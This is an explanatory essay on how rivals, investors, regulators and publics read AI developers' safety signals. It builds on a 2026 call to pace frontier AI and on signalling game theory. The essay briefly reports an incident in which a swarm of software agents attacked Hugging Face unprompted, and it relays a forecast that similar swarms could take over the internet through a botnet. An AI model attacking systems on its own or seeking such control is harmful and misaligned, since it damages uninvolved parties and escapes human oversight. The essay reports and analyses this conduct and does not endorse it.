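# How rivals, investors, regulators and publics misread AI safety signals

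## Safety signals, what they cost and who reads them

A safety signal is a visible act from which outsiders judge how seriously an AI developer or a government takes the dangers of AI. Such acts can include holding back a finished model, slowing down training, funding safety research, letting in outside inspectors or asking for legal limits. Outsiders see the act but not the reason for it. A company may hold back a model because it fears what the model could do, because the model does not work well enough to sell, because the announcement brings publicity, or because it hopes lawmakers will restrict its competitors. Rivals, investors, regulators and the public often explain the same announcement differently, and any of their explanations can be right.

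### A call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same defects could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

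His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like an employee's to check safety practices, report incidents and examine model training as well as the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

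The essay also contains demands aimed at China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Anthropic makes a similar case in a separate policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, where it credits American export controls with defending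 the democracies' lead in computing power.

Of these measures, Anthropic committed on its own only to the embedded evaluators. That commitment has real drawbacks for the company, since outsiders would see trade secrets and might publish embarrassing findings. On the day of the essay, though, it was still a promise, and Anthropic risked only the embarrassment of breaking it. The limits on speed, which would burden a developer most, belong to the second step, which depends on other companies and on governments. By Amodei's account, a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". If the leading companies all slow together, none of them loses its place. The burden of tighter chip controls would fall on Chinese developers and on the firms that sell chips.

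### When an act separates the sincere from the rest

In game theory, the sender is whoever performs the act, here Anthropic, and an audience is a group that sees the act and responds in its own interest. The sender's type is the hidden quality or motive the audience is trying to infer, such as whether the sender's caution is sincere. An audience's prior is what it believed about the sender before the act. The likelihood is how probable the audience thinks the act would be if the sender were of a given type. To update its belief correctly, an audience multiplies its prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

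Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is sincerely cautious. He expects a sincere developer to give evaluators access 90 per cent of the time and an insincere one 30 per cent of the time. If the developer gives access, he should triple his odds that it is sincere, from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43 per cent. A job applicant who agrees with him about the likelihoods but started at 60 per cent ends at about 82 per cent. The two still disagree about whether the developer is probably sincere, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

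A costly signal could settle their disagreement. It is an act that informs observers because it would cost a sender without the claimed quality more than it is worth. Let B stand for what a sender gains from being believed. The types separate, which means that they act differently and so reveal themselves, when

cost to the sincere type ≤ B < cost to any other type.

If B = 10 and acting costs 8 for the sincere developer and 12 for the insincere one, the sincere developer gains 2 by acting and the insincere one would lose 2, so only the sincere one acts. The probability that an insincere developer acts falls to zero. Seeing the act therefore makes the investor and the applicant certain that the developer is sincere, whatever their priors, unless one of them had ruled sincerity out from the start.

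A high cost does not by itself make an act informative. If an act costs both types 9, both perform it and an observer learns nothing, an outcome called pooling. If it costs one type 11 and the other 15, neither performs it, and the sincere developer has no way to prove its sincerity. All these figures are net of side benefits, which are gains from the act other than being believed cautious, such as publicity.

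So a good signal must be harder on insincere companies than on sincere ones. Sarita Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) borrows examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which a slow gazelle can hardly fake, whereas some harmless frogs copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Amodei's essay is closer to the frog's colours, because a chief executive with any motive could have written it with about the same effort. Embedded evaluators are a better candidate, because a company whose practices match its public claims has less to fear from them than a company whose practices do not.

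*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this line of thought to AI policy. It distinguishes four forms of cost: tying hands, where the sender makes a public commitment that would be costly to break; sunk costs, incurred at the start; installment costs, which continue into the future; and reducible costs, incurred up front but partly recoverable. Amodei's pledge tied Anthropic's hands in September and became an installment cost once evaluators moved in. The report defines a costly signal more loosely than the condition above. Its definition covers any statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary costs if it backs down, including promises that both types would make and keep.

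Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also warn that signals can be noisy and can confuse some audiences. Their example is the American government's talk of "democratic AI", which conveys a commitment to certain values but may alienate partners who do not share them, and invites charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. An official who has never had to guard a training method may not see that a company makes a sacrifice when it lets six outsiders examine one.

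A signal can also become less informative when every developer adopts it. Amodei called on governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. If they did, cautious and careless developers would all admit evaluators. That might make AI safer, but observers could no longer use the practice to distinguish between them. Rosenstock describes the general pattern with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

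### Four audiences, four readings

Rosenstock uses "token" for any observable output of a company, from a press release to a silence, and asks how the same token might signal different things to different receivers. She argues that what people hear depends on who they are and on what they believe about the speaker's beliefs, intentions and motives. A company therefore cannot choose which of its acts others will treat as evidence about its ethics. Her paper is a conceptual framework and measures no actual audience, but it implies that a sender cannot work out what an act means without considering who receives it.

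Rivals, both companies and states, have the most to lose from misreading a safety signal. They want to know whether the sender has fallen behind and whether it would take advantage of them if they slowed down too. They can match the restraint, ignore it or speed up. Investors want to know how restraint will affect revenue, and they respond by buying, selling or declining to invest. Anthropic had good reason to think about investors in September 2026 because it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document an American company files to begin offering its shares to the public, as Outlook India reported in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

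Regulators have to judge whether the danger is real and whom the proposed rules would help, and they can adopt the rules, rewrite them or refuse. Publics, including voters, customers and prospective employees, mostly want to know whether they can trust the company. They can vote, protest, buy elsewhere or apply for a job. Their judgements also reach the other audiences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) says that when new recruits came because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

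Four interpretations of restraint recur among these groups. The first is that the sender is weak and slows down because it cannot keep up or lacks the money. The second is that restraint is advertising, since a model too dangerous to release must be powerful. The third is that the sender wants rules that will burden its competitors more, which would be regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. The fourth is that the caution is sincere. More than one can be true, since a company may fear its own models and also welcome the publicity. Amodei complained in the September essay that Anthropic's advocacy had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and the essay brought more. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), found interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before the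 share offering to a proposal that did not go nearly far enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was winning it.

Audiences sometimes have different facts. Outlook India reported that the incident behind Amodei's alarm involved an agent "deployed in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", but Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, not a partner in it. A reader who knew only this milder version would have found the danger a poor explanation for the essay and would reasonably have looked for another motive.

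### When a reading is a misreading

A misreading is an inference about the sender's motive that is false or unsupported by the audience's evidence. These faults can occur separately, since a cynic may guess the motive correctly without looking at any evidence, and a careful observer may reason well from the available facts and still be wrong.

It is hard to show that a reading is false, because outsiders cannot inspect motives. Rosenstock says that intentions cannot be detected. She also notes that a statement of principles may honestly report its writers' intentions and still be useless for predicting what their company will do, so even perfect knowledge of Amodei's mind would not settle what type of sender Anthropic is. In practice, a charge of misreading has to rest mostly on the quality of the evidence, which three indirect tests help to assess.

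By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. It also withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture. Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has much less access and needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. That report supports a suspicious reading, since it shows a company trying to weaken its promise, but it is also some evidence that keeping the promise was a burden.

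Amodei claimed in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted this only in part in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. Actions a company was forced to take can't show whether it is sincere, because an insincere company would have done the same. The arrival of METR's staff is evidence that the September pledge was not empty. It is much weaker evidence of sincere caution, since a company calculating the benefit to its reputation might also let six evaluators in. Slowing down while competitors carried on would distinguish the two motives better, but the September plan did not ask Anthropic to do that.

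Some of Amodei's factual claims are easier to check independently than others. He links to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so sceptics need not rely on his word. His forecast that a swarm "could" be able to take over the internet by some point between March and September 2027 has a deadline, but the word "could" makes it hard to refute. Outsiders will have more trouble checking the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, because the companies hold much of the evidence. Embedded evaluators could examine that evidence, subject to redactions, though CNA also reports the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

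A developer's warning is more likely to be sincere if it is true, because a real danger gives a sincere developer a reason to speak, and the audience no longer needs another motive to explain the warning. Truth does not prove sincerity, since an advertisement can also be accurate. But if the developer knew its claim was false, it would be very hard to argue that it spoke out of sincere caution.

One test of a reading is whether it would change if the act had cost more. Suppose an investor calls the essay marketing. If he would still have called it marketing had Anthropic stopped training new models for six months while OpenAI went on, and would say the same however much Anthropic gave up, then his reading comes from his prior and has little to do with the essay. The same is true of an admirer who would have believed Anthropic was sincere even if it had offered no evaluators. This test can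 mislead when a more dramatic sacrifice also earns more publicity, because the investor then has a good reason to keep his view. It can also tempt a sceptic to keep demanding larger sacrifices. Rosenstock cautions that a cost helps keep a signal honest only as long as honest senders can bear it. If being believed is worth 10 to a developer, an audience that accepts only signals costing 11 or more is asking for proof that even a sincere developer would decline to give.

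## Why one costly act fits several motives

A side benefit can wipe out the loss that keeps insincere developers from copying a costly act. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 10, and acting cost a sincere developer 8 and an insincere one 12. Let the act be the delay of a model, and let the delay also bring press coverage worth 3 to either of them. With b for the side benefit, the types separate when

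cost to the sincere type − b ≤ B < cost to any other type − b.

The insincere developer's net cost is now 12 − 3 = 9, which is less than 10, so it delays its model too and comes out 1 ahead. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, credit the economist Jerker Denrell with a similar result from 1998, that side benefits can destroy an equilibrium in which different types act differently.

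But an audience that knows about the press coverage will stop believing every developer that delays, which limits the damage. The 10 was the value of being believed with certainty. If the value is proportional to belief, a developer whom the audience thinks 60 per cent likely to be sincere gains 6. An insincere developer then breaks even when 10 times the audience's belief, plus the 3 from press coverage, equals the 12 it loses by delaying. This happens at a belief of 0.9. If the audience started at 0.2, its belief after a delay settles at 0.9 when every sincere developer delays and about 3 per cent of insincere ones do. If more of them did, the audience would trust a delay less and faking would no longer be worthwhile. A side benefit of 6 lowers the break-even belief to 0.6, and a side benefit of 10 lowers it to 0.2, where everyone delays and the audience learns nothing from a delay. So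 to show that a developer's restraint is worthless as evidence, a sceptic has to show not only that the developer gained something from it, but that the gain was large compared with what an insincere developer would have lost.

### Four motives and two observers

Audiences seldom know how large a side benefit is, and they usually consider more than two motives. Suppose a developer postpones a finished model by six months. Its motive is sincere caution, regulatory capture, a wish to hide that it is behind, or advertising. A government official who has spent years among lobbyists assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to capture, 0.2 to sincerity and 0.1 to each of the other two. A citizen assigns 0.4 to sincerity and 0.2 to each of the others. Both think a sincere developer would delay with probability 0.6 and a developer with any other motive with probability 0.3.

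For the official, prior times likelihood is 0.12 for sincerity and sums to 0.36 across all four motives, so his belief in sincerity rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.36, or 0.33. The citizen's belief rises to 0.57.

Now suppose the developer announces the delay together with a request for a licensing law that small companies would struggle to satisfy. This is a bundled signal, which pairs restraint with a demand that would benefit the sender. Both observers conclude that a developer seeking regulatory capture would also have delayed with probability 0.6.

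| Motive | Official's prior | After the delay | If capture also has likelihood 0.6 | Citizen's prior | After the delay | If capture also has likelihood 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere caution | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Capture | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Lagging behind | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Advertising | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

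The delay raises the official's belief in sincerity from 0.20 to 0.22, but only because it makes lagging and advertising less plausible. It also raises his belief in capture from 0.60 to 0.67, so he still thinks capture three times as probable as sincerity. A sincere developer would therefore have made him more suspicious of it by delaying.

This calculation does not include the cost of the delay. A twelve-month delay would improve the developer's reputation with the official more only if he thought a sincere developer more likely to accept it than one seeking a licensing law. If he thinks the law would be worth years of lost sales, he has no reason to believe that. Repeated delays are limited in the same way. Suppose the developer delays several models in a row, making the same request each time. The probabilities of lagging and advertising fall towards zero, but the official's belief in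 sincerity rises only towards 0.25 and the citizen's towards 0.67, however many models the developer delays.

### Generosity, payment and image

Bénabou and Tirole explain why observers have trouble separating motives even when they know exactly what reward was on offer. Their model concerns a person who chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, such as giving blood or volunteering. She has an intrinsic concern for the cause, v. She may receive a material reward at a rate y, to which she attaches her own value w. And she gains a reputation, r, for looking generous and not greedy. She contributes up to the point where

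marginal cost of contributing = v + y·w + r.

Observers see how much she gave, so they can work out the sum on the right. They cannot see its parts.

Suppose concern for the cause and appetite for money vary independently across the population, each along a bell curve, and everyone cares equally about reputation. Observers first allow for the reward and reputation that would move an average person. If she gave more than that would predict, they put a fraction ρ of the unexplained motivation down to intrinsic concern, where

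ρ = 1 / (1 + y² × variance of w ÷ variance of v).

With no reward, ρ is 1, so observers attribute the act entirely to her generosity. If the two variances are equal, a reward rate of 1 cuts ρ to one half and a rate of 2 cuts it to one fifth.

The harm therefore comes from differences in how people value a reward. If everyone valued it alike, the variance of w would be zero and ρ would stay at 1, because observers could subtract the reward. (A side benefit of known and equal value did do harm in the example of the delayed model, but only because a developer there could either delay or not, so a sincere one could not do more than a fake.) Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas, which are cheap and worth about the same to everybody. The value of press attention varies more between AI developers. It may be worth a great deal to a company about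 to sell shares and very little to one with a rich parent, and outsiders have to guess how much a given developer values it.

Reputation causes a similar difficulty, because people also differ in how much they want to be admired. The more visible a good deed is, the more these differences matter, and the more readily observers attribute the deed to image-seeking. Bénabou and Tirole remark that boasting about a donation is often self-defeating. They calculate that once visibility is very high, the reputational incentive to behave well grows only with the cube root of visibility, so making a deed eight times as visible doubles the incentive.

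They also find that an act's meaning can reverse once the reward covers everything the person gave up, including her time. Someone who contributes at a net loss shows that she cares less about money than most people do, and someone who contributes at a net profit shows the opposite. If a delay loses a developer $100 million in sales and the attention brings in $90 million, the delay is still some evidence that the company cares about more than money. If the attention brings in $110 million, the same delay suggests a commercial motive.

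Bénabou and Tirole's best evidence is an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could give the money to a cancer charity. Among men, the figures were 28, 37 and 33 per cent. The women's results fit the theory well if, as Bénabou and Tirole assume, women have more reason than men to want to look caring. But the experiment measured how donors behaved, not what others concluded about them, and payment may not deter a firm with shareholders as it can a blood donor. Giving the money away is not a sure remedy either. Bénabou and Tirole warn that people may keep a reward because turning it down would look like a bid for admiration.

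### Higher stakes can tell an audience less

It seems natural to think that a signal becomes more informative as more depends on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that the reverse can happen. Their senders differ in two hidden respects. One is the natural action, meaning what a sender would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. The other is gaming ability, meaning how cheaply it can do more than that. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A companion paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), puts the relationship in its simplest form:

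observed act = natural action + m × β × gaming ability,

where β is how strongly the audience's response depends on the act, and m is how easy the act is to manipulate.

Suppose that, without outside rewards for caution, a developer called Alder would test a new model for three months before release and another called Birch would test for one. Birch has an older product that sells almost as well as the new one, so waiting costs it little, and its gaming ability is 4 against Alder's 1. Let m be 1. When nobody rewards caution, β is 0 and Alder waits three months to Birch's one, so an audience can tell from the delays that Alder is more careful. When β is 0.5, Alder waits three and a half months and Birch three. When β reaches 1, because insurers, recruits and ministers all favour developers that wait, Alder waits four months and Birch five, so an audience that judges by the length of the delay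 will trust the less careful company.

This does not happen in the standard theory of costly signals, which dates from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work. In that theory, senders with more of the desired quality always lose less by doing a little more, so they can always outdo the others. Birch does not fit this theory because it loses little by waiting, for reasons unrelated to caution. How often real developers resemble Birch is an open question, and Frankel and Kartik do not try to answer it for any industry. They call their model deliberately stylised and claim only a qualitative point.

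Their companion paper also works out how an audience should respond. Suppose the audience keeps adjusting until the strength of its response, β, matches what the data then justify, and settles at 0.7. It would judge more accurately if it committed itself to a weaker response, say 0.6. Senders would then exaggerate less, and the data would become good enough to justify a response of 0.75. The audience would still have to stay at 0.6, because responding more strongly would bring the exaggeration back. A regulator might manage this with a published rule. Investors could hardly do so, since any one of them who under-reacted would leave profits for the others to take.

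Frankel and Kartik assume that whatever a sender adds for show is useless to the audience, like the tricks that lift a website in search results. That assumption fits AI badly. If Birch's engineers spend the four extra months finding faults, the public is safer, whatever the company's motive. An audience that cares only about this release can welcome the five-month wait and ignore the motive. But the motive matters to an audience that must predict the next release, when Birch may gain less from waiting.

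### Disagreement about what an act means

So far the official and the citizen have differed only in their priors, but people also disagree about likelihoods, and then the same act can move their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a job applicant and an official both assign a probability of 0.5 to a developer being sincere, and the developer announces at a press conference that it is holding back a model. The applicant believes that worried people speak up, so she puts the probability of such an announcement at 0.6 if the developer is sincere and 0.3 if it isn't. Her belief that it is sincere rises to 0.67. The official believes that a worried developer would have called his office and kept quiet in public, so he puts the same probabilities at 0.2 and 0.4, and his belief falls to 0.33. If they apply the same likelihoods to a second press conference, her belief rises to 0.80 and his falls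 to 0.20.

The applicant and the official disagree about what the developer would otherwise have done. Rosenstock observes that the content of a signal depends as much on the messages the sender did not send as on the one it did. The applicant compares the press conference with silence, while the official compares it with a private warning. They could settle the matter by checking how developers known to be sincere have behaved, but they cannot agree on which developers those are.

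Even a long series of shared signals may not bring observers with different starting views to agree. Under a well-known result in probability theory, two people who watch the same long series of signals will come to agree, however far apart they began, if both know how the evidence relates to the truth and neither has ruled the truth out. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, find that agreement can fail when people are even very slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

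A worked example from Acemoglu and colleagues can be adapted to two investors who watch a developer make thousands of decisions, each plainly careful or plainly careless. The first investor expects a sincere developer to be careful about 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one about 20 per cent. The second expects about 70 and 30 per cent. Both allow a tiny chance that the decisions reveal nothing about sincerity. Suppose 80 per cent of the decisions turn out to be careful. The first investor becomes almost certain that the developer is sincere. The second cannot attribute the difference from his expectations to luck after so many decisions, so he concludes that they were uninformative and returns to his prior. If the first investor initially put the probability of sincerity at one third and the second put it at two thirds, they end at nearly 1 and two thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues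 prove that with those priors the final gap is never less than a third, whatever share of decisions turns out to be careful. Before seeing any decisions, each investor is almost sure that he will learn the truth and that the other will not.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether disagreement lasts depends on how much probability people give to surprising frequencies. In their main example, agreement holds when that probability falls off fast, as in a normal distribution, but breaks down when it falls off slowly. They also show that when the uncertainty is small, beliefs can come very close and stay close for a long time before diverging. The theorems assume an endless series of signals, whereas audiences for AI safety signals have seen a few dozen major acts at most. For these audiences, disagreement over the meaning of a single act, like that between the applicant and the official over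 one press conference, is probably a more common problem than lasting disagreement.

Acemoglu and colleagues add that people may be unsure even whether a piece of evidence supports a claim or counts against it. Radioactive residue at one site suggests that a country has a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites would look like proof. But if inspectors found it in every building in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments. Similarly, a developer that called one model too dangerous to release might alarm its audience, but if it said so of every model, including weak ones, the audience would learn to ignore the warning.

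### When a sender is sincere and also profits

A developer may fear its own model and also stand to gain from a licensing law. The probabilities in the table of four motives add up to 1, as if a developer could have only one motive. If every developer had to be motivated by either capture or sincerity, but not both, any argument for capture would also be an argument against sincerity. It is better to treat caution and profit as separate questions, which gives four kinds of developer. The numbers below are again invented.

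| Kind of developer | Prior | Likelihood of a delay | Belief after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, does not profit | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Cautious and profits | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Profits, not cautious | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Before the delay, the observer thought it 40 per cent likely that the developer was cautious and 80 per cent likely that it would profit from delaying. Afterwards, the observer raised these estimates to 58 and 88 per cent, because a developer with both reasons to delay is the most likely to do so.

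Suppose a journalist then proves that the developer did profit. Belief in its caution falls from 58 to 55 per cent, because profit now explains part of what had been attributed to caution, but it remains well above the initial 40 per cent. The drop would be much larger if profit alone were enough to make a delay almost certain. A sceptic who infers from the profit that the caution was insincere therefore needs to calculate how far the profit lowers the probability of caution, and the result may not support the inference.

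Defenders of a developer also skip a step when they treat proof that it sincerely worries about danger as proof that it would delay a release without the publicity. Suppose three companies each face a delay that would cost 12 units. The first values the reduced danger at 13 and the publicity at 2, the second values them at 2 and 13, and the third at 7 and 8. Each company's total benefit is 15, so all three delay, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Without the publicity, only the first would still delay. The third is sincerely worried about the danger, but it would release the model because it values reducing that danger at 7, less than the 12 it would lose by delaying.

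People within a company may also support the same act for different reasons. The head of safety may want a delay because she fears the model, and the head of sales may agree because scarcity helps him sell. If either could have blocked the delay, it depended on both reasons, so neither was the only real one.

### How the sender would act if caution stopped paying

An audience does better to ask how the sender would act if the danger were the same but caution brought no praise, publicity or helpful regulations. Frankel and Kartik's "natural action" is a formal version of this idea. A company that holds back a model because a catastrophe would bankrupt it is acting out of self-interest, but it would do the same without those rewards, so for most purposes its caution is as good as that of a company with selfless motives.

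A company's motives might not matter if caution were always in its interest. Rosenstock discusses the political scientist Russell Hardin's idea of trust as "encapsulated self-interest", on which I can trust you if it is in your interest to take account of mine. A regulator backed by a firm liability law might be content with that. He would need to know how long the law will last and whether it covers the danger in question, but he could ignore the company's character. Most rewards for caution in AI are less dependable, because share offerings finish, journalists move on and elections change who writes the rules. Rosenstock finds more promise in the philosopher Karen Jones's account, on which someone is trustworthy if she is competent and would treat the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to act as they expect. This again concerns what she would do, including when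 being reliable is against her interest.

The natural action is hidden, but comparisons can help estimate it. Suppose an audience knows that Birch waited five months with one model, when the rewards for patience were at full strength, and three months with another, when they were half as strong. Halving the reward cut the wait by two months, so removing the rest should cut it by two more, leaving the one month that Birch would in fact wait unprompted. The estimate would be much rougher for real companies, because it assumes that the two models were equally dangerous, that the company's response to rewards is linear, and that outsiders can measure the rewards. Even so, if a developer has been careful only when care was fashionable, its audience has some evidence of how it would act without the rewards.

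Unpublicised restraint would be the most telling evidence of a developer's motives because, like an anonymous donation, it earns no public credit. Bénabou and Tirole report that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 per cent of donations. Quiet restraint by AI developers may be rare too, or merely hard to find, since a developer that reveals its restraint can then get credit for it. Evidence from a court case, a former employee or an outside evaluator with access to internal records is harder to explain as a performance, although a company that expects such scrutiny may perform for it as well. A lack of quiet restraint is only weak evidence against a developer, because one that believes its warnings has good reason to make them publicly so that others take precautions too.

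## What changes when several audiences watch the same act

A developer that warns the public about its own model also warns its shareholders, its competitors and the officials who might regulate it. The developer knows this in advance, so the response it expects from one audience changes what it can credibly tell another. For example, shareholders who follow a public hearing may keep a developer honest with a minister or give it a reason to mislead him.

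### Two audiences for one claim

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents the simplest model of this situation. Cheap talk means claims that bind nobody, can't be verified and don't in themselves leave the sender worse off. In the model, a sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Two receivers don't, and each has to choose between two actions, one suited to each state. Neither receiver cares what the other does, but the sender cares about both choices.

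Suppose a developer's safeguards are either heavy, meaning they slow it down a lot, or light, and the developer knows which. A regulator will excuse it from further rules only if he thinks its safeguards are already heavy. Investors will put in more money only if they think its safeguards are light. When the safeguards are heavy, let v₁ be the developer's gain if the regulator believes they are heavy rather than light. When they are light, let v₂ be its gain if he believes they are light rather than heavy. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains with the investors. A negative gain means the developer would rather the audience got it wrong.

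In a private meeting with the regulator, the developer can be believed when

v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0,

and the same goes for w₁ and w₂ with the investors. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the developer has to tell them the same story. It can be believed when

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

If the developer would be honest with each audience in private, it will also be honest in public, because none of the four gains is negative and so neither sum is. But it may be honest in public without being honest in both private meetings. The gains below are invented to fit three of the cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish. Each pair gives the gain with heavy safeguards, then the gain with light ones.

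| Case | Gains with regulator | Gains with investors | Sums | Where the developer is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −2, 2 | 1, 1 | Only in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, 1 | 2, 4 | In public, and in private with the regulator |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | Only in private with the regulator |

Under mutual discipline, the developer always wants the regulator to think its safeguards are heavy and investors to think they are light, so neither should believe what it tells them in private. In public, the developer does better by telling the truth in either case. If its safeguards are heavy, saying so gains it an exemption worth 3 and loses it 2 among investors. If they are light, saying so gains it 2 among investors and loses it an exemption worth only 1. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a firm may be in this position when it wants a high credit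 rating from bond-raters and low wage demands from its union.

However, opposite temptations are not enough to make a developer honest. The exemption in this example is worth 3 to a developer with heavy safeguards, because new rules would add to a large existing burden, and 1 to a developer with light ones. If it were worth 3 to both, a developer with light safeguards would gain 2 and lose 3 by admitting it, so it would claim to have heavy ones. In general, if each audience's favour is worth the same to the developer whatever the truth, its net gain from honesty when its safeguards are heavy is the negative of its net gain when they are light, so it prefers to tell the same story in both cases. A regulator who hears a developer complain about its burdens in front of its investors should therefore ask whether a developer with light safeguards would have made the same complaint, and not believe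 it merely because it was awkward to make.

As an example of one-sided discipline, suppose the regulator is instead scheduling a licensing review, which should be in the autumn if safeguards slow the developer a lot and in the spring if they don't. A review at the wrong time lowers the developer's payoff by 3, so the developer wants the regulator to know the truth. In a private meeting with investors, the developer would always claim that its safeguards are light. If it made that claim publicly when its safeguards were heavy, it would gain 1 from investors but lose 3 from the mistimed review. Investors can therefore rely on the developer's public statement, even though they should ignore the same statement made in private.

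The last case has the same review, but a mistimed one now causes a loss of only 1, and a developer with heavy safeguards needs money so badly that it loses 3 by admitting to them in front of investors. The developer would tell the regulator the truth in private, but in public it claims light safeguards whatever the truth, so neither audience learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons think the same could happen at summits, where leaders who might be frank in private would only posture if the public could hear every word.

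Discipline can turn into subversion as the stakes change. If the gains with the regulator stay at 1 and 1, the regulator's presence keeps the developer honest with both audiences as long as the developer loses no more than 1 among investors by admitting to heavy safeguards. If it would lose more than 1, the investors' presence makes it dishonest with both. A developer could cross that threshold by becoming more dependent on outside money, with no change in its character.

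Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model. Adding it would make honesty easier. If the risk that a journalist exposes a lie lowers the developer's payoff from lying by 2 on average, the sum in the subversion case rises from −2 to 0, which is just enough for honesty.

Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. Senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest talk than in games where it allows only meaningless talk, and adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first. These results support the basic logic. But an experimenter sets everyone's payoffs, while an AI developer's audiences have to guess how much it needs its investors.

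### When a developer would rather be vague

Even where honest talk is possible, the model has another outcome in which the sender says nothing useful and nobody listens. Farrell and Gibbons doubt that this outcome would last if both audiences would act on the same assumption when told nothing. The sender could point out that it has a reason to persuade them only if its claim is true, and they would have no good counterargument. This argument fails when the audiences would act on opposite assumptions.

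Suppose the regulator and the investors both think a developer is equally likely to have heavy or light safeguards. If they hear nothing more, both rationally avoid the mistake they consider worse. The regulator thinks overburdening a developer that already has heavy safeguards is twice as bad as exempting one with light safeguards, so he grants the exemption. The investors think missing a fast developer is twice as bad as backing a slow one, so they invest.

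With the gains from the case of mutual discipline, a developer gets 3 by saying nothing if its safeguards are heavy and 2 if they are light. It gets 1 by telling the truth in either case, so it would rather say nothing, even though it could speak credibly in public. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss who has two candidates for a promotion and wants to keep both. Each candidate will stay as long as she has a fair chance, so he does best not to say who will get the promotion.

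The model therefore predicts that a developer will make vague statements when two audiences already treat it favourably for incompatible reasons. If it promises "rigorous but efficient" safety testing, the regulator can focus on the rigour and investors on the efficiency. A specific figure, such as the number of weeks testing added to the last release, would disappoint one of them.

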